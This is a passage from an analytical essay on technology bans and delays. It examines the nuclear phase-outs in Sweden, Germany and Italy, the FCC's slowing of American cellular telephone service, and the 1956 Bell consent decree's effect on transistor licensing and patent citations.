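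Parliament then decided that the last reactor should close by 2010. But the number of running reactors doubled, from six at the time of the phase-out vote to twelve by 1985, and by the late 1980s they supplied nearly half of Sweden's electricity. As the deadline approached, closing them all looked very expensive, and in 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 date.

Swedish politicians forced the closure of both reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. The plant stood about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes had complained about it for years. Four more Swedish reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, but their owners made the decision, citing low electricity prices, the cost of safety upgrades and a special tax on reactors. These closures were partly political too because of the tax, which parliament later abolished.

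In 2010 Sweden's parliament voted by a majority of two to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites, but no company did. In 2024 a further change removed the cap of ten reactors and allowed new sites.

### Germany leaves twice

The German anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s with local opposition to a plant at Wyhl, near the French border. It grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. Rising costs also discouraged construction, and no company started building a reactor in Germany after 1982.

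The Greens entered Germany's federal government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The coalition's phase-out law of 2002 banned new commercial reactors and gave each existing reactor an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. Owners could move allowances between plants. The government had negotiated the terms with the utilities, and the last reactor was expected to close in the early 2020s.

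In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years, which was expected to bring the companies around €73 billion in extra profits. Within days of the Fukushima accident on March 11, 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors for good and to set a closing date for each of the other nine, the last in December 2022. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, parliament gave the last three reactors a few more months, and they closed on April 15, 2023.

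The companies sued over their losses. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

### What the German phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, built a counterfactual from Germany's own power plants because no other country could serve as a good control. As Deschenes explains in *Out of phase*, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each plant would generate, given electricity demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and grid limits. They then compared the case with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running after 2011. With the reactors running, the other plants have less demand to meet, and the model predicts which of them would have cut back.

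Coal plants and net imports from neighbouring countries replaced most of the lost electricity. The annual costs in the paper's 2019 working version were as follows.

| Effect of the closures | Cost, in billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| More expensive operation of the power system | 1.6 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Deaths from local air pollution | 8.7 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
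| Net cost | 11.9 |

Deaths account for most of the estimated cost of the phase-out. Jarvis and his co-authors estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, based on how much more each fossil plant ran, how many people lived around it and how much the extra pollution would harm them. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that they valued each death at $7.9 million and counted only people living in Germany, though the pollution also drifts into neighbouring countries.

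The version published in 2022 gives a much lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Currency explains little of the gap, since $12 billion was about €11 billion in 2019. Deschenes says the published analysis runs through 2019. The later years may have lowered the average, because Germany was burning less coal by then and an extra reactor would have displaced less of it. The rest of the difference is probably mostly in the number of deaths or the value placed on them, because no other item is big enough. But deaths alone can't explain the bottom of the range. Operating costs and climate damage came to about €3 billion in the working version, while deaths make up most of the total in the published one. If they still do at €3 billion, the other two items must have fallen by at least half.

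The most serious objection is that the paper assumes the reactors closed in 2011 would otherwise have kept running. Under the 2002 law, several of them would have used up their allowances within a few years anyway. The paper therefore estimates the cost of having no phase-out at all. That is a sensible thing to estimate, but the cost of Merkel's reversal relative to the 2002 law must be smaller.

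Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it sped up investment in wind and solar. If so, Germany would have built fewer turbines had it kept its reactors, and keeping them would have saved less coal. Deschenes replies that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the team allowed for faster growth in renewables. The estimate of climate damage is less certain. The European Union caps carbon emissions from power plants, so when German plants burn more coal they use permits that somebody else would have used, and total emissions may rise by much less than Germany's do. The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the choice of medical evidence. The working version relied on ESCAPE, a European research project that found a stronger link between fine particles and mortality than older American studies did. Using the American results might cut the estimate by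 about half, while including the neighbouring countries would raise it again.

Whether the phase-out was worth these costs depends mainly on how likely and how bad a nuclear accident would be. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 7,250 reactor-years, or about one every 900 years for a group of eight reactors. If an accident costs $200 billion, roughly the official bill for Fukushima, then the expected cost is

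(8 / 7,250) × $200 billion ≈ $0.2 billion a year.

This is close to the benefit in the table. A cost of even €3 billion a year would be justified only if an accident cost about €2.7 trillion or happened about fourteen times as often. The accident rate is based on only two accidents, so the true rate could well be several times higher, but Germany's reactors were also better designed than Chernobyl's.

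Many supporters rejected this way of deciding. The ethics commission that Merkel appointed in 2011 included scientists, politicians and church leaders. Some members held that a disaster with no clear limit in space or time shouldn't go into a cost-benefit calculation. Others were willing to weigh nuclear power against the alternatives, but thought Germany could replace it with something less dangerous within a decade. Both groups pointed out that the Fukushima disaster had happened in a rich country with excellent engineers, and both worried about leaving radioactive waste to later generations.

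The second group's argument is sound only if what replaces nuclear power is less dangerous, and for most of the 2010s much of the replacement was coal. A country that wanted to close both its nuclear and coal plants could have closed the coal plants first. Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. He suggests that people remember the fear after Chernobyl but cannot tell which deaths a particular coal plant caused.

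### How much did protest matter?

One survey of protest movements estimated that protest raised the probability of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. The estimate is an informal judgment based on a few hours of reading about each movement.

The estimate seems reasonable for the marches of 2011. Merkel announced the suspension three days after the tsunami, before the largest demonstrations, and less than two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state her party had governed for nearly 58 years. Her party lost, and the Greens took over the state government. The accident and the election probably mattered more to her than the crowds did. But the estimate looks low for the movement as a whole. Without the decades of protest that began at Wyhl, there might have been no Green Party to pass the 2002 law or to threaten Merkel in 2011.

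French opponents of nuclear power also held large protests but achieved much less. AI Impacts notes that the French government announced its reactor programme in 1974 without a debate in parliament. Protest seems to have worked in Germany largely because it could turn into votes. Germany's electoral system gives seats to any party with 5 percent of the vote, while the French system makes it hard for small parties to win seats.

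### Did the bans slow nuclear power elsewhere?

The three bans closed a small share of the world's nuclear capacity, about 6 percent of the 2010 total. Germany shut about 20 gigawatts, and Italy and Sweden together closed less than 3 more for political reasons. China has added about twice the three countries' combined closures since 2010.

The timing is also wrong for the bans to explain the worldwide slump. Construction began on more than 40 reactors in 1976 but on only a handful a year by the early 1990s, a decade before Germany's first phase-out law. Countries without bans stopped building too. France, which gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, connected no new reactors between the end of 1999 and December 2024. It already had about as many as it could use. The reactor it connected that month, at Flamanville, had taken 17 years to build. Berlusconi's government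 had hoped to build the same type, so Italy might still have few or no new reactors even if Italians had voted the other way in 2011.

South Korea was aiming for 60 percent nuclear electricity but stalled at about 30 percent. AI Impacts attributes this to Fukushima and to a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013. A later government planned a phase-out, and its successor reversed the plan. Korean companies kept building reactors throughout and exported four to the United Arab Emirates. China had 13 reactors in 2010 and has nearly 60 now, with about 30 more under construction. It stopped approving new ones for a year and a half after the Fukushima accident, but there is no sign that Germany's law slowed it down.

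A national ban could also affect other countries by inspiring imitation. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) quotes a representative of a Spanish clean-energy trade association, who recalls Germany as the model for Spain's plan to close its reactors: "We are following them." Spain had not closed any reactors under the plan when conservative, pro-nuclear parties won the general election of November 29, 2026. Belgium, which also had a phase-out law, repealed it in 2025.

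Europe also lost companies that knew how to build reactors. Siemens, which had built Germany's reactors, left the nuclear business in 2011 and cited the phase-out. French engineers kept much of the knowledge, since Siemens had helped design the type of reactor now running at Flamanville.

Reactor design has advanced since the 1970s, although some people say it has stood still everywhere. South Korea developed its own large reactor and started the first in 2016. The American AP1000, which first ran in China in 2018, can cool itself for three days after losing all power. The best example is the pebble-bed reactor, which German engineers worked on from the 1960s. It uses helium as a coolant and holds its fuel in balls about the size of a tennis ball. Germany shut its last one in 1989, after technical faults and arguments about money. China took up the idea and put a pebble-bed plant into commercial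 operation in December 2023, eight months after Germany's last reactors closed. When engineers cut off the active cooling in tests that year, the plant's reactors cooled down by themselves.

The claim is more accurate about cost. Almost all new reactors still use water as a coolant, as reactors did in the 1960s, and newer designs have mostly made nuclear power safer rather than cheaper. The three bans can't explain this, because the countries that kept building reactors could have made them cheaper if they had known how.

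### How durable were the bans?

Italy closed its reactors within three years and has gone 36 years without a working one. Sweden set a 30-year deadline and later reversed the decision. Germany's 2002 law allowed about two decades, but a new government undid much of it after eight years, and the phase-out might never have resumed without the Fukushima accident. Three countries are too few to prove much, but a distant deadline gives opponents of a phase-out several elections in which to win, and reopening a closed plant is much harder than keeping an open one running.

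On September 23, 2026, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law permitting nuclear power, by 81 votes to 51. The two referendums did not prevent this because they had repealed particular laws and left parliament free to pass others. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* argues that the law is constitutional but that the votes still carry political weight. The law does not approve any reactors, but gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. ABC News cites a June survey in which about 55 percent of Italians supported new types of reactor, and support was highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

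Money may be a bigger obstacle than public opinion. The government wants small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories. The industry expects a 300-megawatt one to cost €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt. The Vogtle reactors, even with their overruns, cost about $14,000 per kilowatt. Michele Governatori of the Italian think tank ECCO expects the new rules to show that few private investors are interested.

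Sweden has gone further and is investing public money in new reactors. In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 percent stake in Videberg Kraft, a company that plans to build three small Rolls-Royce reactors near the existing Ringhals plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The reactors would supply more than 1,400 megawatts, somewhat more than Barsebäck did. Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026) reports that the Swedish government expects the European Commission to approve the aid in late 2027, so full construction is at least a year away. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that the centre-right parties forming a new government in November agreed to keep the focus on nuclear power.

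Investors still remember Sweden's phase-out, and a government inquiry has proposed a new kind of compensation for reactors that close because of political decisions (Regeringskansliet, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*, 2026). This compensation would make another phase-out more expensive for the government that orders it.

Germans are again debating nuclear power, but the law has not changed. The far-right AfD proposed reopening reactors in March 2026, and the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026) found veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly against going back. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that in June a group of former plant managers and engineers told the government that a restart was technically feasible. But by 2025 all three owners of the last reactors had ruled out a restart, and they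 have been dismantling the plants. ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that specialists in the economy ministry doubt new small reactors are ready for the market, so these don't look like a quick alternative either.

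## The delay of the mobile telephone in the United States

The American regulators who delayed the mobile telephone had nothing against it, whereas the German and Italian governments meant to end nuclear power. An engineer at Bell Labs described a cellular telephone network in 1947, but the first commercial one in the United States didn't open until October 1983. Regulation probably caused four to six years of that delay. Key parts of the technology weren't practical until the early 1970s, so Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier* goes much too far in blaming the government for nearly the whole gap. The best-known estimates of the loss to consumers, $85 billion to $100 billion, are probably too high.

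### The Bell System and the commission

For most of the twentieth century, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran most of the country's telephones. Its group of companies, the Bell System, included local telephone companies, the long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research arm Bell Labs. Local companies usually had a monopoly in their area, and regulators controlled their prices.

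The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in 1934, decides who may use which radio frequencies, except those the federal government uses. Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so nobody can start a radio service without the FCC's permission.

Bell opened its first mobile telephone service in St. Louis in 1946. By 1948, according to IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, it had networks in almost 100 cities and highway corridors, and customers carried 80 pounds of equipment in their vehicles. A single powerful transmitter served each city. Young (1979), in *Advanced Mobile Phone Service*, Bell Labs' own account, explains that it reached customers up to 25 miles away but could interfere with calls on the same channel 60 to 100 miles away. The Bell engineer Joel Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that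 Manhattan had only three channels in one of the main frequency bands, so only three people could use that band at once. Customers paid 10 to 20 times as much as for a home telephone, and many cities had long waiting lists. At the end of 1977 the country had about 143,000 of these telephones.

### How cells multiply channels

A cellular network replaces a single powerful transmitter with many weak ones, each covering a small area called a cell. Cells far enough apart can use the same frequencies at the same time.

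With one big transmitter, a city that has 280 channels can carry 280 calls at once. If the phone company instead divides the city into 70 cells with 40 channels each, every group of seven neighbouring cells uses all 280 channels, and the next group uses them again. The city can then carry 70 × 40 = 2,800 calls at once. If the company halves the radius of every cell, about four times as many cells fit, and the capacity rises to about 11,200 calls.

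Because cars move, the network has to work out which cell each telephone is in, and when a car crosses a boundary it has to switch the call to a new transmitter and channel without interrupting the conversation. D. H. Ring, who set out the cellular idea at Bell Labs in 1947, knew this would be hard. Morven's *More information on “Ring’s Ma Bell* quotes his memorandum as warning that the final objective "cannot be realized for a long time to come".

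### Why permission took so long

In 1947 AT&T asked the FCC for 40 megahertz of spectrum, about as much as seven television channels use. The FCC refused, saying that no suitable frequencies were available. According to Reason, it also preferred services that were not "in the nature of convenience or luxury". In 1949 it reserved a large band for new television channels instead. AT&T asked again in 1958, and the FCC took no action for ten years.

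Broadcasters left much of this spectrum empty. In 1952 the FCC planned for 2,002 television stations, but only 603 were on the air by 1962. In 1968 the FCC opened a proceeding on whether to give channels 70 to 83 to mobile radio. Two years later it set aside 64 megahertz for cellular telephones and asked companies for proposals. AT&T submitted a detailed design in December 1971.

The argument then turned to who should run the service. AT&T wanted one network in each city, reasonably arguing that two would duplicate equipment and use the spectrum less efficiently. It later estimated that cutting each network's spectrum from 64 megahertz to 20 raised the cost per customer, excluding the telephone, from about $650 to $1,600 (Davis, *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*). But a single network would probably have meant another monopoly for AT&T. The small companies that already sold mobile service,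 called radio common carriers, expected it to put them out of business.

In 1974 the FCC decided to allow one mobile telephone network per city, run by the telephone company. In 1975 it let any qualified carrier apply for the licence. The radio common carriers sued anyway, arguing that Bell would win every licence because it had the technology. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC in 1976 but warned that rival applicants would tie up almost every large city in hearings and appeals. In 1979 AT&T proposed two networks per city, one for the telephone company and one for a radio common carrier. The FCC adopted that arrangement in its final orders of 1981 and 1982.

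Other companies also objected. Broadcasters wanted to keep their channels, and taxi and delivery firms wanted the frequencies for their own radios. Motorola sold most of those radios, partly because the 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of that business. It lobbied against AT&T's plans, even though one of its executives made the first call from a handheld cellular telephone in 1973. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* points out that future customers had no lobby, since few of them had heard of the service.

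Low forecasts also made the delay seem unimportant. In 1980 the consultants McKinsey told AT&T to expect 900,000 cellular telephones in the country by 2000. The actual number was over 109 million. Reason magazine suggests that AT&T, which had a lucrative monopoly on ordinary telephones, pushed less hard for mobile ones because it expected little demand for them.

Even after the FCC settled the rules, it was slow to choose the companies. It received 194 applications for the 30 largest markets and at first tried to compare them on their merits. It then switched to a lottery, which drew more than 90,000 applications for the smaller markets, many from people who had no interest in running a telephone network. The FCC didn't finish handing out licences until 1989.

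The slowdown in cellular networks was a side effect of the FCC's procedures, which let every objector cause more delay. The FCC was trying to divide up scarce frequencies and prevent a monopoly, although some companies tried to block the networks.

### When the technology was ready

Reason dates the delay from 1945, when the head of the FCC predicted that millions of Americans would soon carry "handie-talkies". But a cellular telephone must be able to use any of several hundred channels, and in the radios of the 1940s, each extra frequency required two more quartz crystals and another position on a switch. Young says a circuit that could produce many frequencies from a few crystals became practical and affordable only in the early 1970s.

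Another obstacle was that following cars from cell to cell required telephone exchanges controlled by software, which telephone companies were only starting to install in the 1960s. The telephones also needed to process data, and Intel did not release the first microprocessor until 1971. According to Engel, some people at Bell Labs still doubted around 1970 that the system would work.

Defenders of the longer estimate could reply that Bell might have solved these problems sooner if the FCC had granted the spectrum in 1958, because engineers work on what they expect to be able to sell. This is partly right, since Bell began its main development programme only after the FCC opened its proceeding in 1968. More channels would also have let the old kind of car telephone reach more people. But AT&T couldn't have done much to hurry the microprocessor, which grew out of a much larger electronics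 industry. The early refusals probably deprived Americans of a better car telephone service in the 1950s and 1960s, and perhaps of a few years of cellular research, but not of decades of cellular service.

In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley argued that the mobile telephone had been delayed by ten years in the United States. They thought networks could have been running in 1973 if the FCC had issued licences straight after its 1970 decision. That seems too early, because AT&T described its design only at the end of 1971 and had not yet tested it at full scale.

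Developing a mobile telephone system could take many years even without a fight over licences. The Nordic public telephone agencies developed their shared system, NMT, between 1969 and 1981, according to Karlsson and Lugn (2015) in *How Was Present-Day Ericsson Born?*. In the mid-1970s one critic objected that a single filter in each telephone would take up three litres. Ericsson's *NMT approved as standard* quotes a planner who agreed but had expected parts to be smaller by the time the system opened. Sweden, Norway and Denmark did not order their exchanges until the autumn of 1978, according to Ericsson's *The decision on the NMT exchange*.

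| | First commercial cellular service | Lead over the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (Tokyo) | 1979 | about 4 years |
| Sweden | October 1981 | 2 years |
| United States (Chicago) | October 1983 | – |

If the United States would otherwise have launched mobile telephone service alongside Japan and the Nordic countries, regulation delayed it by two to four years. The delay may have been longer, because Bell Labs was at least as advanced as anyone in 1971 and might have launched first. Engel says those countries simply built the system Bell had published. That seems unfair to the Nordic engineers, whom Karlsson and Lugn credit with their own design.

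Bell's trial in Chicago is better evidence of the delay's length than either foreign launch. Its local company, Illinois Bell, applied in July 1975 to build a test network. Motorola and the radio common carriers objected, and the FCC took 20 months to approve it. From January 1979 the ten-cell network served a trial market of up to 2,000 real customers, who were very satisfied with its quality, according to Davis. The United States had a working system in the year Tokyo's opened, but Chicago waited almost five more years for commercial service. With the 20 months for approval, the total is about six and a half years. Turning the trial into a business would have taken some of that time anyway, so four to six years is a reasonable estimate of the delay.

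### How to value a service that did not exist

Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to measure what consumers lost from the delay. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997) starts from the "virtual price", the price at which the last customer would give up the service. When regulators forbid a service, the effect on consumers is the same as if it were priced at least that high.

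Suppose that in some town nobody would pay $100 a month for a mobile telephone, and that each $1 off the price attracts ten more customers. At $50 there are 500. The keenest would have paid almost $100, so they gain nearly $50 a month, while the last to sign up gain almost nothing. The total gain is the area of a triangle:

½ × 500 × ($100 − $50) = $12,500 a month.

Forbidding the service costs consumers the entire $12,500. If a monopolist offers it at $60, 400 people buy it and gain ½ × 400 × $40 = $8,000, so the high price costs consumers only $4,500. Hausman's main point is that keeping a new product off the market usually hurts consumers much more than letting someone overcharge for it.

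To estimate the real demand curve, he compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest American markets from 1989 to 1993. A 1 percent rise in price reduced the number of subscribers by about 0.5 percent. If the demand curve is a straight line, the price would have to roughly triple, from $49 a month to about $145, before no one would subscribe. The average subscriber gains half the difference, or $48 a month. For the 42 million subscribers of 1996, the total gain is about $24 billion a year. Using a curved demand line, he estimated the gain at $50 billion a year, with a standard error of $23 billion.

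Hausman then asked what Americans lost in 1983 alone, if they could by then have had the service for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in billions of 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | 49.8 |
| Price 50 percent higher | 33.5 |
| Price 50 percent higher, and half the demand | 16.7 |

He estimated the loss over the whole delay, which he took to be seven to ten years, at close to $100 billion. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had earlier estimated it at about $85 billion, according to Hausman, or more than $86 billion, according to Kwerel and Williams in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*.

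### Was the loss really $100 billion?

In a comment published with Hausman's paper, the economist Ariel Pakes disliked the statistics but found the lower figures believable, since at least one business customer would surely pay over $100 a month. The value of the service is fairly certain for the 1990s but much more doubtful for the 1970s and early 1980s.

Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, pointed out in a second comment that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, that is $72 a month at the 1983 price and $7 at the 1991 price. With the straight-line demand curve above, an extra $65 a month would deter two-thirds of subscribers and cut the annual benefit from $24 billion to about $2.5 billion. A straight line probably understates what the keenest users would pay, but a price increase of 50 percent still looks far too small.

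Actual sales after 1983 support the same conclusion. The United States reached one million subscribers in 1987, four years after the launch. If growth was steady, those four years amounted to about two million subscriber-years, worth little more than $1 billion at $48 a month. Even if the first customers valued their telephones at five times that price, a launch five years earlier would have been worth only several billion dollars to consumers by 1983.

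The loss could still be far larger if an earlier start would have kept the United States years ahead into the 1990s. That depends on whether the market grew because people gradually got used to the service or because telephones got cheaper. Japan's four-year head start evidently wasn't enough to bring rapid growth. Morishima, in *Systematic Survey of Technological Development in Public Mobile Communication Systems*, attributes the surge in Japanese subscribers to new competitors after 1985 and to a rule change in the mid-1990s that let customers buy their telephones outright.

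The best argument that the delay did some good is that it allowed more competition. Rosston noted that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have created one operator per city, whereas customers in 1983 could expect two. But the second operator would have to be worth a great deal to justify the wait. In the example of the town, a five-year ban costs consumers as much as paying the monopolist's higher price for almost 14 years. The FCC could also have licensed one company at once and a second one later.

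The long proceeding had a more lasting effect on manufacturers. In 1974 the FCC barred AT&T from making mobile telephones, so that it wouldn't both run the service and supply the equipment. AT&T had to share its technology with Motorola and Japanese companies so that its future customers would have telephones. By the time the FCC lifted the ban in 1981, AT&T was far behind, and it later gave up on the market, according to Davis. Japanese companies meanwhile sold cellular systems in the Middle East and the Pacific. American companies sold few abroad, though Davis also blames incompatible national standards and governments' political preferences. Motorola did much better, and by 2006 it was selling more than 200 million cellphones a year.

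## The 1956 Bell settlement and the licensing of the transistor

The 1956 settlement ended the government's suit to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The Bell System stayed whole, but it had to share its patents for free and keep out of other industries, including Motorola's radio business. The suit was meant to increase competition in telephone equipment, but the settlement did little to achieve that. Inventors in other industries made more use of Bell's patents afterwards, and the suit probably helped to spread the transistor, the tiny switch on which all computer chips depend. The measured gain from the free patents is modest, and nobody has measured what the country lost by keeping Bell out of computing.

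### How Bell avoided a breakup

In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore made over 90 percent of American telephone equipment. In January 1949 the Justice Department charged that Bell was shutting out other manufacturers by using these exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents. It wanted the court to split Western Electric into three competing companies, all independent of AT&T, and to require AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone for a reasonable fee.

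But the Defense Department depended on Bell. Bell Labs had worked on radar and enciphering machines during the Second World War, and Bell ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In February 1952 the president of Bell Labs asked the Secretary of Defense to help get the suit suspended until the end of the Korean War. The Attorney General refused, according to Judge Greene's opinion in a later case against AT&T, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982). Watzinger and colleagues write that Bell did get the suspension. Either way, the court record has no entries between the autumn of 1951 and April 1953.

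Bell's position improved when President Eisenhower took office in 1953. That June the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, talked to AT&T's general counsel at a conference in West Virginia. By the lawyer's account, Brownell wanted to "get rid of the case" and thought AT&T could easily find practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. The new Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, then sent Brownell a letter, which Greene notes AT&T had drafted, saying that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

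In mid-1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it would accept. The only major one was compulsory licensing. Investors seem to have welcomed the negotiations, since AT&T's shares had gained about 11 percent relative to those of other large companies early that year, when the talks became serious. On January 24, 1956, a judge in New Jersey approved the consent decree after a brief hearing.

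Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory". A House subcommittee investigated it and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still Bell's exclusive supplier. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division during the negotiations, had described licensing as "only good window dressing" in 1954. He thought Western Electric was too far ahead for licensees to catch up, but that confining Bell to a regulated business would be enough to prevent excessive prices.

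### What the decree required

Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to exchange patents with it. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents but could not turn an applicant away. It also had to sell American licensees the drawings and specifications they needed to make the product.

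The decree's other main term confined AT&T to regulated communications services and Western Electric to the types of equipment the Bell System used. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981) lists the exceptions. The most important allowed work for the federal government, so Bell could go on developing weapons. Bell could also keep selling telephone directory advertisements and making an artificial larynx. But it had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that supplied sound equipment to film studios and had sales of $16 million in 1955, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting.

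Only about 42 percent of the free patents were mainly useful for telephones and telegraphs. Bell Labs did a great deal of basic science and war work, so the rest covered a wide range of other fields. These included audio equipment, measuring instruments, computers and cars, and Bell sold nothing in most of these industries.

### The transistor before the decree

Bell had already licensed its most important invention, the transistor, to other companies before the decree. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley of Bell Labs made the first working transistor in 1947. It was a small piece of semiconductor that could amplify an electric current or switch it on and off. Vacuum tubes did the same job, but they were bulky and often burned out.

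Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, describe how Bell spread knowledge of the transistor. In September 1951 it invited engineers who worked on military equipment to visit Bell Labs and learn about the device. In April 1952 more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. The course included a tour of Western Electric's factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell published the lectures as books, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

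More than 30 companies then bought licences. Each paid Bell a $25,000 advance on royalties. In 1950 the royalty was 5 percent of a transistor's price, and from 1953 it was 2 percent. At 2 percent, the advance covered a company's first $1.25 million of sales. Bell charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on such devices.

Several companies that took up the technology became famous for it. Jack Kilby attended the course for a firm called Centralab and later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Texas Instruments, then small, hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs to make transistors in quantity. Sony was struggling to stay in business when it applied for a licence in 1953. By 1957 it had released a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

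### Did the suit make Bell share it?

Bell began teaching and licensing the transistor about four years before the decree, when the suit still threatened to break the company up. The suit could have prompted Bell to do this, but the decree came too late to be the cause.

The 1949 complaint accused Bell of denying telegraph companies the basic patents on the vacuum tube. Refusing to license the transistor, the vacuum tube's successor, would have given the government excellent evidence. Historians cited by Nagler and colleagues think Bell's managers kept the terms generous to avoid drawing attention to the company's market power. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, called the suit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry". He thought liberal licensing allowed Teal to build up Texas Instruments and Shockley to start his company in Palo Alto, which began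 the growth of Silicon Valley.

Bell also had its own reasons to license the transistor. Engineers at Bell Labs hoped outsiders would make transistors better and cheaper, which would help Bell as a large user. Jack Morton, who led the effort to produce transistors at scale, argued for licensing on these grounds. The internal memos that describe this hope date from about a decade later, when licensing already looked wise, so they may make the decision seem more far-sighted than it was. Still, Bell had licensed patents to other companies before, usually for 1 to 6 percent of sales, and charged less if a company offered its own patents in return.

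Bell would very likely have licensed the transistor to big electronics companies without a lawsuit. The suit probably had more effect on the terms. Bell offered a standard price that didn't depend on having patents to trade, which was most valuable to small companies like Sony. This is a judgment about motives, which patent data can't settle.

### What happened when the patents became free

The effect of the decree itself is easier to study. Watzinger and colleagues counted other companies' citations to Bell's patents, which inventors still had to cite after the patents became free to use. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, so that the suit couldn't have affected what Bell chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents that had other owners but were in the same technical class, came out in the same year and had received the same number of citations before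 1949. Between 1949 and 1954 the two groups received citations at almost the same rate, which makes the comparison more credible.

In the study's 2017 version, Bell patents received 0.135 citations a year from 1955 to 1960, against an expected 0.115. That is an increase of 17 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 7 to 28 percent. If all 7,820 patents gained as much, the total over six years was

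0.02 × 7,820 × 6 ≈ 938 extra citations.

The Patent Office granted more than 40,000 patents in most of those years, so this was a small addition to American invention. The extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion at modern prices, or $5.8 billion in the version published in 2020, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). Both figures are upper limits because they assume nobody would have made any of these inventions without the free licences.

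Individual inventors and young, small companies made about 70 percent of the additional citations to Bell patents, though they normally made only a third of all such citations. This group includes anyone who had filed a first patent within the past ten years and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Its citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, small companies had few patents to trade Bell for a cheaper licence, so they had the most to gain from a free one.

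The rise began in 1955, a year before the decree. This timing would be a serious problem for crediting the decree with the rise if the decree had been a surprise, but Bell evidently expected it. Patents issued after the decree could still earn royalties, and in the first half of 1955 Bell began to delay its applications at the Patent Office. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version puts the start of the rise in 1956, which would remove the problem.

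General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which gained nothing new from the decree, did not cite Bell's patents more after it. If the increase in citations had come from a boom in Bell's fields, these companies' citations should have risen too. Nor did the increase come from former Bell employees who had taken their knowledge elsewhere.

This is good evidence that the decree increased citations, though not necessarily invention. Patent examiners add some citations. A company might also have been reluctant to cite a Bell patent while it owed Bell money for using it, but willing once the patent was free. The test with General Electric and the others can't rule this out, because their position never changed. A citation also doesn't show whether anyone sold a product.

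The claim that the decree permanently raised American innovation is weaker. Watzinger and colleagues also compared narrow patent categories containing at least one free Bell patent with categories in the same field containing none. They report 25 percent more applications in the Bell categories. The approximate averages behind that figure are as follows.

| Patent applications per category per year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 |
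|---|---|---|
| Categories with a free Bell patent | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Categories without one | 2.2 | 2.7 |

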